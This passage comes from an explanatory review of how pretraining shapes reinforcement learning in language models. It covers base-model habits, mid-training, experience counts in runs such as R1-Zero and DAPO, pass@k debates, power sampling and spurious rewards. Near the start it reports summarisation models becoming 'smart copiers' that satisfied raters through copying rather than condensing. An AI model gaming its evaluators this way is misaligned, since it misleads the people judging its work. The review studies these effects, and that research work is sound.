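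Summarising articles proved harder. After 60,000 comparisons, the models had become what Ziegler and colleagues call "smart copiers", which copied whole sentences from the article and skipped irrelevant opening remarks. Raters preferred these summaries to human-written ones, but not to the article's first three sentences. Some raters may have treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy. Reinforcement learning had taught the models to select sentences but not to condense an article in their own words.

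OpenAI applied the same approach to GPT-3 in InstructGPT (2022) to make it follow users' instructions, and ChatGPT grew out of that work. The main gain was again more helpful responses, and the model did not learn to work through long problems.

### Was there a threshold in 2024?

Lambert says that "multiple sources" suggest reinforcement learning for reasoning became viable only with base models from about 2024, because models first had to reach a minimum level of capability. He does not name the sources in his lecture, but the timing of published results fits the claim. Researchers had trained language models on automatically checked answers since at least 2022, but the gains levelled off after a few rounds. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero, trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model from the previous month, had learned to reason at length.

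The chronology cannot show that better base models were the cause, because other changes came at about the same time. Lambert also credits more stable training methods and the use of mathematics and code, where rewards are reliable.

Models of the same age also responded very differently to reinforcement learning. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *OctoThinker* that most successful attempts to reproduce R1-Zero on smaller models used Alibaba's Qwen family, while Meta's Llama models proved difficult. Yet Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 came out within days of each other in September 2024. A model's age is therefore at best a rough indicator of whether it is a good starting point.

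### Why Qwen improved and Llama did not

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compared the two families on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Solving the puzzle requires search but hardly any mathematical knowledge.

Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B started with similarly low scores and received identical reinforcement learning for 250 steps. Qwen's answers grew longer and more accurate from about step 30, and its final score was about 60%, compared with 30% for Llama.

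The team then looked for four habits in the models' written reasoning: checking results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama. It even showed them more often than Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than twenty times its size.

To find out whether these habits caused the difference, the researchers trained Llama briefly on different kinds of text before repeating the reinforcement learning.

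| Llama's extra training before reinforcement learning | Result on Countdown afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| Countdown answers with empty or placeholder reasoning | About 30–35% |
| Countdown solutions that show the habits | Matched or exceeded Qwen |
| Solutions that show the habits but reach wrong answers | Same as with right answers |
| Mathematical web text rich in the habits | Comparable to Qwen |
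| Mathematical web text with few of the habits | Limited improvement |

The fourth row shows that Llama needed examples of trying an approach, checking it and trying another. The examples did not have to reach correct solutions, because training could reward those later. The placeholder control rules out the explanation that Llama only needed room to write longer answers.

When the examples contained all four habits, reinforcement learning increased backtracking and checking but reduced the use of subgoals and working backwards. Poor preparation could also make a model stop using habits it already had, as Qwen did after training on empty reasoning.

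In the two web-text conditions, a larger Qwen model sorted documents by how often the habits appeared and rewrote both sets in the same question-and-answer format. Each set contained only 8.3 million tokens, far fewer than pretraining uses. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the habits caused the improvement, though only for one puzzle and one model size. Gandhi and colleagues expect other tasks to depend on other habits.

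### Preparing a model with mid-training

Wang and colleagues tested the same two models on ordinary mathematics problems, where knowledge matters as well as search. Qwen improved on every test. Llama's scores barely rose, and they fell on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Llama tended to give a final answer at once and then repeat itself until it reached the limit of 4,096 tokens.

The researchers then put Llama through different versions of mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on selected data, and ran the same reinforcement learning after each. Llama improved substantially under reinforcement learning after mid-training on 20 billion tokens from a carefully filtered collection of mathematical web pages, but it gained little and still fell into repetition after the same amount from another well-known mathematical collection. Adding long worked solutions improved the results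 further but made training unstable until the researchers started with a short limit on answer length and raised it in stages.

Wang and colleagues trained their final models on 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, followed by 20 billion with more worked solutions. One version of this training raised Llama-3.2-3B's score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, from 7.4% to 25.8% before any reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, the model performed about as well as Qwen2.5-3B. The training used about 26,000 times as much text as Gandhi and colleagues needed for Countdown. Teaching a few habits for one puzzle evidently takes much less text than preparing a model for mathematics in general, although Wang and colleagues did not look for the smallest amount that would work.

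Xiaomi designed a model around this idea. *MiMo* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained on about 25 trillion tokens in three stages. The first stage used a broad mixture of data. The second raised the share of mathematics and code to about 70%. The third added about 10% synthetic data, made up of answers from more advanced reasoning models, including solutions to mathematics and coding problems.

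Before reinforcement learning, MiMo solved 32.9% of the problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard contest for school students. Qwen2.5-7B solved 10.1%, Llama-3.1-8B 0.3% and Gemma-2-9B none. Reinforcement learning directly on the MiMo base model raised its score to 56.4%. On GSM8K, an easier test, MiMo's base model scored 75.2%, below Qwen2.5-7B's 80.2%. General mathematical skill can therefore be a poor guide to whether a model will find its first successes on hard problems.

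MiMo is weaker evidence about mid-training than the Llama experiments, because the models being compared differ in much more than their last stages of pretraining. Xiaomi did not train a second MiMo without the extra mathematics and code. Lambert still cites MiMo for the finding that mid-training limits how well a model can perform after reinforcement learning.

The synthetic solutions also mean that the prior did not come from human writing alone. Wang and colleagues likewise used solutions from DeepSeek's reasoning models, which had been trained with reinforcement learning. Some of what these base models knew before their own reinforcement learning began therefore came from earlier reinforcement learning on other models.

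### Starting before pretraining has finished

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested directly how little pretraining is enough for reinforcement learning to work. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them high-quality mathematics, and saved copies during training. They then trained each copy with the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO, using 32 attempts per question, until it stopped improving. For comparison, they trained the copies to imitate worked solutions, with and without reinforcement learning afterwards.

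After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, the model solved about 2% of GSM8K problems. Reinforcement learning raised this to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens on, reinforcement learning alone matched the usual method of training the model to imitate worked solutions before reinforcement learning, when each was given one attempt per problem.

If the 2% success rate applied equally to every question, about 48% of groups of 32 attempts would contain at least one right answer. By a widely used rule of thumb, a model of this size should be trained on about 20 billion tokens, so 4 billion is very early in training. The model was only slightly larger than the GPT-2 that Ziegler and colleagues had used in 2019. So on easy problems, reinforcement learning can work with models far weaker than the leading base models of 2024, at least when the pretraining text contains plenty of mathematics.

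Some runs that started from copies pretrained on 4 to 10 billion tokens failed to improve at all, depending only on the random seed. The February blog version, *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), reports the best of four seeds for these early copies, so a typical run might do worse than the 18%. In one failed run, the training reward rose almost exactly as it did in a successful run, but on new problems the model earned little beyond the small reward for correct formatting.

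On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, reinforcement learning added 5 to 10 percentage points but still scored below imitation. Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies. A model with 4 billion parameters scored higher than the small one both before and after reinforcement learning, but gained no more from it. When they added 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics to the small model's pretraining, reinforcement learning produced a much larger gain and matched imitation. But the added text included more than a billion tokens of worked solutions to MATH-style problems, so the result supports pretraining on text close to the task and may not hold for mathematical text in general.

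More attempts did not make up for a weak start. In a separate test on questions the model rarely answered correctly, 64 attempts per question led to about the same final score as 5.

### What a usable start consists of

First, the pretrained model must sometimes succeed, because a group of attempts that all fail gives it no direction for learning. Bansal and colleagues found that the more problems a copy of the model could solve within k tries (its pass@k) before reinforcement learning, the better it performed afterwards. Xiaomi lowered this requirement for MiMo by giving partial credit for programs that passed only the easier tests.

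The model must succeed often enough on average, and its attempts at the same problem must also vary in outcome. Suppose two models both have a 10% success rate. One always solves the same 10% of problems and never solves the rest, while the other has a 10% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. With 16 attempts per problem, the first model never produces a group with both right and wrong answers, so GRPO has nothing to learn from. The second produces a mixed group for 81% of problems.

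A model that scores higher before reinforcement learning can still fall behind during it. Xiaomi tried a light round of imitation to teach MiMo the expected answer format before reinforcement learning. That version began ahead of the plain base model but fell behind it within about 500 steps. The imitation may have narrowed the range of solutions that the model tried. A much heavier round of imitation, however, raised the final score on the 2024 examination from 56.4% to 68.2%.

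*Learning to Reason as Action Abstractions with Scalable Mid-Training RL*, a paper from Apple by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, treats mid-training as pruning that removes most possible actions and leaves a small set for reinforcement learning to choose from. CALM pruned in this way when it cut billions of commands to 30. In the paper's theory, pruning speeds up learning but does harm if it removes an action that the task needs.

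Their analysis also favours fewer, larger decisions, which shorten the chain of actions that must all go right. They therefore designed a form of mid-training that groups small steps into larger ones. On two coding benchmarks, models trained this way scored an average of 4 points more than models given ordinary next-token training, and later reinforcement learning was faster and reached higher scores.

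The remaining requirement is that the model has habits that reward can strengthen, which ordinary test scores can miss entirely. Qwen and Llama began Countdown with similar scores but improved by different amounts. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern in two versions of Llama, one mid-trained on 70 billion tokens and the other on 100 billion. Both did about equally well on tests, but the second improved more under reinforcement learning.

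Such habits also matter for agents. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) applied the same reinforcement learning to models with different earlier training on three agent benchmarks. Models that had learned from the consequences of their own actions, without rewards, as well as from imitating experts reached higher final scores than models that had only imitated experts. On ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, their lead grew during reinforcement learning.

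## How much experience does reinforcement learning need from a pretrained start?

Documented training runs from a pretrained start range from about ten thousand attempts to more than five million. Measured in attempts, the largest runs use far more experience than the Atari agents that Irpan complained about in 2018. A pretrained start reduces the experience needed, but researchers can see this only by comparing learners with different prior knowledge on the same task. The attempt counts also exclude the trillions of tokens used in pretraining.

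### Attempts in documented runs

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one large run in detail. DeepSeek took its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and trained it with GRPO on questions in mathematics, programming, science and logic. It gave the model no worked solutions, only rewards for a right final answer and for keeping to the required format. Each step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, and training lasted 10,400 steps:

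10,400 × 32 × 16 = 5,324,800 answers

The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). If it had started with a 15.6% chance of answering each training question correctly, 93% of groups of 16 answers would have contained at least one correct answer. DeepSeek therefore had correct answers to reinforce from the first step.

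The number of tokens is harder to determine. DeepSeek capped each answer at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and at 65,536 after that, so the run produced at most 211 billion tokens, and probably far fewer. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2025), answers that a related model wrote later averaged about 6,100 tokens in mathematics and 7,400 in code. At 6,000 tokens per answer, R1-Zero would have written about 32 billion tokens. This is a rough estimate because its answers grew longer during training.

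*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, came with its code and data. The team sampled 512 questions at a time from a set of 17,000, and the model answered each one 16 times. Training raised the base model, Qwen2.5-32B, from near 0% to 50% on the same examination. DeepSeek had reached 47% with its own recipe on that base model. Both teams used 512 answers per weight update, and DAPO needed half as many updates, so it learned from about half as many answers. That count excludes the groups DAPO generated but discarded because their answers were all right or all wrong.

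The DAPO team's first attempt, with ordinary GRPO, reached only 30%. All three runs started from the same pretrained model, so the prior cannot explain the differences between them. Better algorithms still reduce the experience a learner needs, as they did when Rainbow improved on DQN.

Runs that start from a more fully trained model use far fewer attempts. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an existing coding model, using a total of 13,824 attempts at 1,700 software tasks from their company, Surge AI. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes runs of 10,240 attempts each. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a model learned to repair code without working as an agent, and training levelled off after 40 to 50 steps of 2,048 answers each.

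| Run | Questions per step × answers to each | Steps | Total attempts | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, *DeepSeek-R1* | 32 × 16 | 10,400 | 5.3 million | AIME 2024: 15.6% to 77.9% |
| *DAPO* | 512 × 16 | Half the updates of DeepSeek's run on the same base model | 8,192 per sampling round | AIME 2024: near 0% to 50% |
| Code repair, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* | 128 × 16 | 40–50 | 82,000–102,000 | SWE-bench Verified: 41.9% to 44.3% |
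| Coding agent, Mehta and colleagues | 16 × 8 | 108 | 13,824 | SWE-Bench Pro: 60.1% to 64.8%; Terminal-Bench 2.1: 67.4% to 82.0% |

Kimi could learn from so few attempts partly because it already had most of the skill it needed. On DeepSWE, a test that asks for new features in existing software, its median failed attempt already passed 86% of the checks for the requested feature. Typically it had built most of the feature and missed one or two requirements. Reinforcement learning taught it to complete tasks more often, and it also improved on tests unlike the training tasks.

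The reward also helped because attempts could earn different amounts even when none succeeded completely. It was based on the fraction of checks an attempt passed, but on tasks with existing software, it dropped to zero if the agent broke something that had worked before.

The table doesn't include the training that produced Kimi K2.7 Code, and the experience a run appears to need depends on how much of the earlier training is counted. *Olmo 3* (2025) shows how much can come before reinforcement learning. Its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model first learned from about 2.3 million worked answers, many of them written by other companies' reasoning models, and then from pairs of better and worse answers. By that point it scored 62.7% on the 2025 examination, and reinforcement learning raised this only to 64.6%. The developers ran reinforcement learning on the 32-billion-parameter version for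 750 steps, then continued to 2,300 for a later release and found that it was still improving.

### One question and two million answers

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a single problem to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model already pretrained on a great deal of mathematics. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved this problem, a geometry question about a circle, in 22% of attempts. Training on it raised the model's MATH500 score from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached after training on 1,209 problems that included this one.

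Training needed only one question, but the model answered it about two million times. Each of the 2,000 steps used 128 copies of the question, with eight answers to each copy, or 1,024 answers per step. Wang and colleagues point out that their method does not save computation and may need more of it.

Much of the improvement also had little to do with mathematics. The original model often failed to put its final answer in the required box, and up to 40% of its answers on MATH500 ended in repetition. Rewarding only the correct format raised the score by about 29 points, and rewarding right answers added roughly another eight.

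Nearly every problem the team tried produced a gain of 30 points or more. The exceptions were problems on which the model rarely earned a reward, as expected, since it needs an occasional success to start learning. The model soon answered its one training problem correctly almost every time, but its test scores kept rising for more than a thousand steps. Because a bonus for varied answers led the model to keep making some mistakes, some groups of answers still contained both right and wrong ones. Eventually the model surrounded its solution to the training problem with multilingual gibberish, but its answers to other problems stayed readable.

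*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) found that training on a single well-chosen mathematics problem also improved performance in physics, chemistry and biology. A synthetic problem designed to combine several subjects did better still. These experiments show that a pretrained model can learn from very few different tasks, though it may still need many attempts at them.

### Comparing answers with Atari frames

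By Irpan's reading, Rainbow needed 18 million frames, or 4.5 million decisions, to match a human on the median Atari game. If each token counts as a decision, R1-Zero's 32 billion tokens are about 7,000 times as many. Rainbow's frames amount to 83 hours of play, or about 500 games if a game lasts ten minutes, and R1-Zero wrote more than 10,000 times as many answers. Taken at face value, these figures would mean the pretrained model learned far more slowly.

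But the units measure different things. An Atari agent chooses one of at most 18 joystick actions, and the game responds with a new picture and perhaps some points. A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of many thousands, but the preceding text often makes the choice almost certain. R1-Zero gets no outside response until a program checks its finished answer, so 6,000 tokens of reasoning produce a single result.

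Agents that use a computer are closer to the Atari case, because they get a response to each command. Kimi's median attempt on DeepSWE took 150 steps before training and 98 afterwards. If its training attempts were about as long, the whole run contained between 1.4 and 2.1 million steps, fewer than Rainbow's 4.5 million decisions on one game. But each command can start a program that runs for minutes, so it may take far more time than moving a joystick.

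The tasks also differ greatly in scope. Hessel and colleagues trained a separate Rainbow agent for each game, whereas R1-Zero is one model trained on tens of thousands of questions. DeepSeek says the run went through its questions 1.6 times, which would mean about 26 answers to each. But its published list of about 80,000 reasoning questions implies about 67. Either way, the model made only a few dozen attempts at any one question, and what it learned carried over to exam problems outside the training set.

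R1-Zero still practised far more than any student does. Contestants have three hours for the examination's 15 problems, or 12 minutes each. At that pace, a person would need about 120 years without a break to produce R1-Zero's 5.3 million training answers. Many of the training questions were easier than examination problems, so this estimate is probably too high.

### The same task from different starts

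In 2022 OpenAI compared a pretrained start with a random one in the video game Minecraft. For its method, Video PreTraining (VPT), contractors recorded their key presses and mouse movements during about 2,000 hours of play. A network learned from these recordings to infer which actions a player had taken in a video. OpenAI used this network to label about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the internet, then trained a second network to imitate the players.

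OpenAI then used reinforcement learning, with rewards for collecting the items that lead to a diamond pickaxe. Making one usually takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes, or about 24,000 actions. The pretrained agent learned to do it in 2.5% of ten-minute episodes. The agent that started from random weights earned almost no reward, even though the intermediate items counted, so we can't calculate from this comparison how much experience pretraining saved. DreamerV3, another algorithm, later learned to collect diamonds from scratch, so the failure was partly due to OpenAI's method.

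VPT learned its prior from recordings of the game it then played. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its prior from an ordinary language model, Qwen-1.5, with its weights unchanged. The language model receives a description of the situation and a list of permitted actions, and makes five proposals. A separate network, trained on rewards as in DQN, estimates the value of each, and the agent favours those with high estimates.

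CALM divided the work similarly, but its GPT-2 first had to train on transcripts of text games. Yan and colleagues show that, with enough proposals, their agent chooses each action according to the same formula as the Bayesian update that Korbak and Perez described. The language model's proposals are the prior, and the estimated future reward is the evidence. The agent therefore cannot choose an action that the language model never proposes.

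The clearest comparison used a text version of the cooking game Overcooked. The agent had to chop a tomato and a lettuce and then deliver a salad, for a reward of 0.2 per chopped ingredient and 1 for the delivery. It learned from a fixed set of recorded steps, without playing the game during training. The researchers ran conservative Q-learning, a standard algorithm for learning from recorded data, with and without the language model's proposals.

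| Recorded steps | Average reward without the language model | Average reward with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 1.01 |
| 4,000 | 0.32 | 1.19 |
| 12,000 | 0.32 | – |
| 24,000 | 1.33 | 1.31 |

Without the prior, the agent learned to chop the ingredients but didn't learn to deliver the salad until somewhere between 12,000 and 24,000 steps. With the prior, it succeeded most of the time after about 1,000 steps, which is over 90% fewer. After 24,000 steps, both agents did equally well, so here the prior made learning faster without raising the final score.

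The household text game ALFWorld is harder to learn from scratch because it offers up to 50 actions at a time and gives a reward only at the goal. On the tasks used in training, the 7-billion-parameter language model alone completed 19%, conservative Q-learning without the prior completed 3%, and the two together completed 80%. On new tasks, the language model alone completed 4% and the combination completed 46%.

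The saving in experience depends on having a prior that is good enough for the task. A smaller version of Qwen, with 4 billion parameters, completed none of the training tasks alone. It completed 27% when the network trained with the larger model chose among five of its proposals, so the proposals evidently included useful actions even though its single choices failed. But an agent built on Flan-T5, a still smaller language model with under a billion parameters, struggled in ALFWorld when the researchers trained it directly on rewards.

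These games have short lists of legal actions, and the saving of more than 90% comes from one recipe in one game. But the task and the learning algorithm stay the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of a language prior better than any comparison between R1-Zero and an Atari agent.

### Learning in words

The methods described so far learn from experience by changing a network's weights or estimating the value of actions. A language model can also learn by writing down what went wrong. GEPA, a method that Agrawal and colleagues introduced in 2025, improves the model's instructions without changing its weights.

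The system tries a task a few times with its current prompt. A language model then reads the transcripts and any feedback, such as an error message or a list of unmet requirements, and proposes a revised prompt. If the revision does better on those examples, GEPA tests it more widely and adds it to a pool. It keeps prompts that are best on some examples, even if their average is lower, so that it can build on different strategies.

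Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, which they gave 24,000 rollouts per task. On a test of following precise instructions, GEPA scored higher than GRPO and reached its best prompt with 678 rollouts, about 35 times fewer. Most of GEPA's rollouts went into choosing between prompts rather than writing new ones.

The saving comes from learning more per attempt. If a program returns the message "the answer must contain exactly three paragraphs", GRPO reduces the failure to a low reward and may need many attempts before the weights favour three paragraphs. A model that can read the message can put the rule into its prompt after one failure. Kurenkov complained in 2018 that agents had to infer the rules of a game from thousands of losses, when a person would ask for an explanation. A network with random weights could not use an explanation, because it would not understand the words.

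In their experiment with one training problem, Wang and colleagues also tried putting a single problem and the model's own solution in the prompt, without training. This raised the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Math from 51.0% to 75.4% on MATH500. Reinforcement learning on the same problem, with 1,024 answers per step, raised it from 51.0% to 79.2%. Part of both gains came from following the expected format, but one worked example in the prompt produced most of the improvement that reinforcement learning produced with hundreds of thousands of attempts.

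Learning in words is limited by how much a prompt can hold, and it works poorly for skills that take long practice or are hard to describe. GEPA also works best when failures come with useful feedback, whereas the checker for R1-Zero's mathematics questions returned only whether the answer was right.

### The whole bill

R1-Zero's base model was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That is about 460 times the estimated 32 billion tokens that R1-Zero generated during reinforcement learning, and about 70 times the upper limit of 211 billion.

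A person who heard or read 150 words a minute for 16 hours a day would take in about 4.2 billion words in 80 years, or roughly 5.6 billion tokens. The base model was trained on more than 2,500 times as many tokens. This comparison counts only words, so it leaves out what people learn by seeing and handling things, as well as anything they inherit through evolution.

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* acknowledges that the web pages used for pretraining included many answers written by OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek had not added them deliberately. Those answers reflect the models' own training, so a complete account of the experience behind R1 would have to include some of the experience behind other companies' models.

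The cost looks different when many tasks share it. If P is the experience used in pretraining, N is the number of tasks that the pretrained model serves, and c is the additional experience each task needs, the average total per task is

P/N + c

With P at 14.8 trillion tokens and c at 32 billion, as in R1-Zero's run, each task's share of pretraining falls below the tokens used for its own reinforcement learning once the model serves about 460 tasks. A smaller c raises that number. Kimi's 13,824 attempts used at most 3.6 billion tokens, given the limit on their length, so with the same P the model would have to serve at least 4,000 tasks of that size before pretraining stopped being the larger part. Released models serve millions of people with many different needs, and most of them type a request and do no training, so c is close to zero for them.

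An Atari agent in 2018 had no pretraining, so its P was zero and it learned each new game from scratch. Irpan's complaint was about c, the experience needed to learn a new task. Most of his remedies that involved prior knowledge, such as fine-tuning, transfer and an "ImageNet for control", would have required a lot of training at the start so that later tasks needed less experience. Irpan also thought that sample efficiency mattered little where experience was easy to obtain. This was true of the text that language models learn from, because people had already written it.

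Botvinick and colleagues had also argued that fast learning depends on earlier slow learning. Pretraining is slow learning of this kind, and it has greatly reduced the experience needed to learn many new tasks, but it has not made learning from scratch more efficient. When pretraining data is counted, Lake and colleagues' comparison with people has become less favourable to machines, because a language model has read thousands of lifetimes' worth of text before it starts a task, whereas DQN started with nothing.

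## Does reinforcement learning add abilities or bring out what pretraining put there?

If, after reinforcement learning, a model can solve only the problems its base model could already solve, then pretraining supplied the ability and rewards only selected it. Developers could then raise the limit on what models can do only by pretraining better ones. Reinforcement learning has no such limit in Go, where AlphaGo Zero learned without human games and became better than any human player. Since 2025, researchers have been testing whether language models have one. On standard mathematics tests, most of the gain comes from making existing abilities more reliable. But in controlled experiments on tasks that pretraining covered only partly, models learned to solve problems they practically could not solve before.

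### Counting successes over many attempts

Most of these tests use pass@k, the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts. For a model that succeeds 5% of the time, the chance with 64 independent attempts is

pass@64 = 1 − 0.95^64 ≈ 0.96

Researchers don't know a model's true success rate, so they collect n answers to each problem, where n is at least k, and count the number c that are correct. They then estimate

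pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k that contain no correct answer. If one answer out of four is right, for example, three of the six possible pairs contain it, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50%. Putting the observed rate of 25% into the simpler formula would give 44%, and on average that shortcut comes out too low. The score for a test is the average over its problems.

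Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and after training it solves one 80% of the time and never solves the other. Its pass@1 rises from 5% to 40%, while its pass@64 falls from 96% to 50%.

### Base models catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B, with versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better on six mathematics tests when each model had one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, one of the six tests, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Programming and visual reasoning showed the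 same trend, although the starting models there had already learned to follow instructions.

The team also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
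| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

In the first 150 steps, the model's accuracy on new problems more than doubled, and its 256-attempt score fell by less than a point, or about seven problems. Models trained with three other algorithms ended slightly above the base model at 256 attempts. Most of the first model's decline at 256 attempts came later, when it was improving quickly on its training problems but hardly at all on new ones. Part of the narrowing may therefore come from training too long on a small set of problems.

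The trained models also solved few problems that their starting models could not. Of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In one block of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that its starting model had missed.

Yue and colleagues call the pretrained prior a "double-edged sword". It makes a first success possible, but an answer that departs far from the prior is usually nonsense and earns no reward, so training keeps reinforcing the kinds of answer the model already tends to give. A model trained instead to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions solved well over the share of problems its base model did, at every number of attempts. The limit therefore came from the training method, since the same network could learn to solve more problems.

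Newer models behave similarly. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and tested it on 120 AIME problems. Training raised its score from 10.3% to 19.8% with one attempt per problem, but barely changed it with 256 attempts, from 61.6% to 61.4%. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that Qwen3-14B gained 2.1 points with one attempt but fell from 66.7% to 63.3% with 64 attempts.

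### What many attempts can and cannot show

At large k, a model can reach the right answer by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would be right once in a thousand attempts on average. With 256 attempts per problem, it would guess the right answer at least once on about 23% of the problems, and with 1,024 attempts, on about 64%.

Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the rarest successes, on problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, each model had 25 such problems. The base model reached the answer by valid reasoning at least once on 24 of its 25, and the trained model on 23. On AIME, after the team removed problems that were easy to guess, the base model had valid reasoning for five of the six problems the team could judge, and the trained model for four of six. Base models can clearly reason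 their way to some rare answers, but these samples are too small to show which model can reach more. The programming results are stronger evidence, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

A second difficulty is deciding how many attempts to allow. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a model's capability boundary as the set of problems it could solve at least once with unlimited attempts. By that standard almost nothing is new, because a language model gives every string a nonzero probability unless the sampling method rules out unlikely tokens. But a base model that would need 10^15 attempts to solve a problem cannot solve it in any useful sense. Whether an ability counts as new therefore depends on the chosen limit, such as 256 attempts.

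The comparison also leaves out how to find the one correct answer among 256. A proof checker or program tests can pick it out, but someone asking a medical question has no such checker. For that person, raising the success rate from 5% to 80% is a large improvement even if pass@256 falls.

### Getting similar gains without training

If reinforcement learning only makes likely answers likelier, a different way of sampling from the base model should have the same effect. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) raised the base model's probability for each complete answer to the fourth power and rescaled the results to add up to one. If a model gives one solution a probability of 40% and six others 10% each, the first ends up with about 98%. The procedure uses no rewards, so it helps only if the model's likely answers also tend to be right.

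The method revises an answer repeatedly because it is impossible to list every possible answer. The model writes part of an answer, then rewrites it from a random point onward. The method keeps one of the two versions, using a rule based on their probabilities. This takes about nine times as many tokens as writing one answer normally. The usual shortcut, low-temperature sampling, sharpens each token choice separately, without accounting for what could follow it.

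| Test (Qwen2.5-Math-7B) | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, competition mathematics | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| HumanEval, programming | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| GPQA, science | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |

On mathematics, power sampling achieved 87% of GRPO's gain, and low temperature alone achieved two thirds. The GRPO model had trained only on mathematics, which may explain why it did worse on programming. Karan and Du also report that power sampling beat GRPO by much more on a Phi-3.5 model, but GRPO was a weak baseline there because it had barely improved the model in mathematics and had made it worse at programming.

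On the harder AIME problems, however, Zhang, Lu and colleagues found that power sampling from Qwen3 models did no better overall than always choosing the likeliest token. Even on MATH500, it recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning across three models. Part of the difference from the results above arises because their baseline sampling already used a reduced temperature. But on hard problems, the base model's likeliest answers are also often wrong, and sharpening can't correct them.

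The same team then generated answers with the base model, substituting a few tokens from the trained model. At each token, their program compared the two models' most likely next tokens. If these differed, it used the trained model's token. Otherwise, the base model continued writing. About 4% of the tokens came from the trained model, and the mixture scored 18.4% on AIME, compared with 10.0% for the base model and 19.3% for the trained one. An average answer had about 6,200 tokens, so roughly 250 came from the trained model, and each of those could affect everything after it.

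Some of the gain was surprisingly shallow. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35% of it. But a rule that inserted "Wait" after certain formulas, to imitate the trained model's habit of checking itself, cut accuracy to 4.5%. The trained model had learned when to stop and check. At 256 attempts the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems, significantly more than the trained model's 61.4%. Its lead over the base model was almost as large but could be due to chance. Still, the result suggests that a model can have learned useful things even if its pass@256 is low.

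### Rewards that carry no information

A reward unrelated to the right answer cannot teach a model mathematics, so any improvement it produces must come from something the model already had. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several such rewards and measured the change in its MATH500 score, which started at 49.4%.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH500, in points |
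|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: a coin toss decided | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The same uninformative rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse. Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen often reasons by writing Python code, although it cannot run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training with any of the rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to about 90% or more. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, that shift would have added about 8 points, so it can explain only part of the 21-point gain from random rewards.

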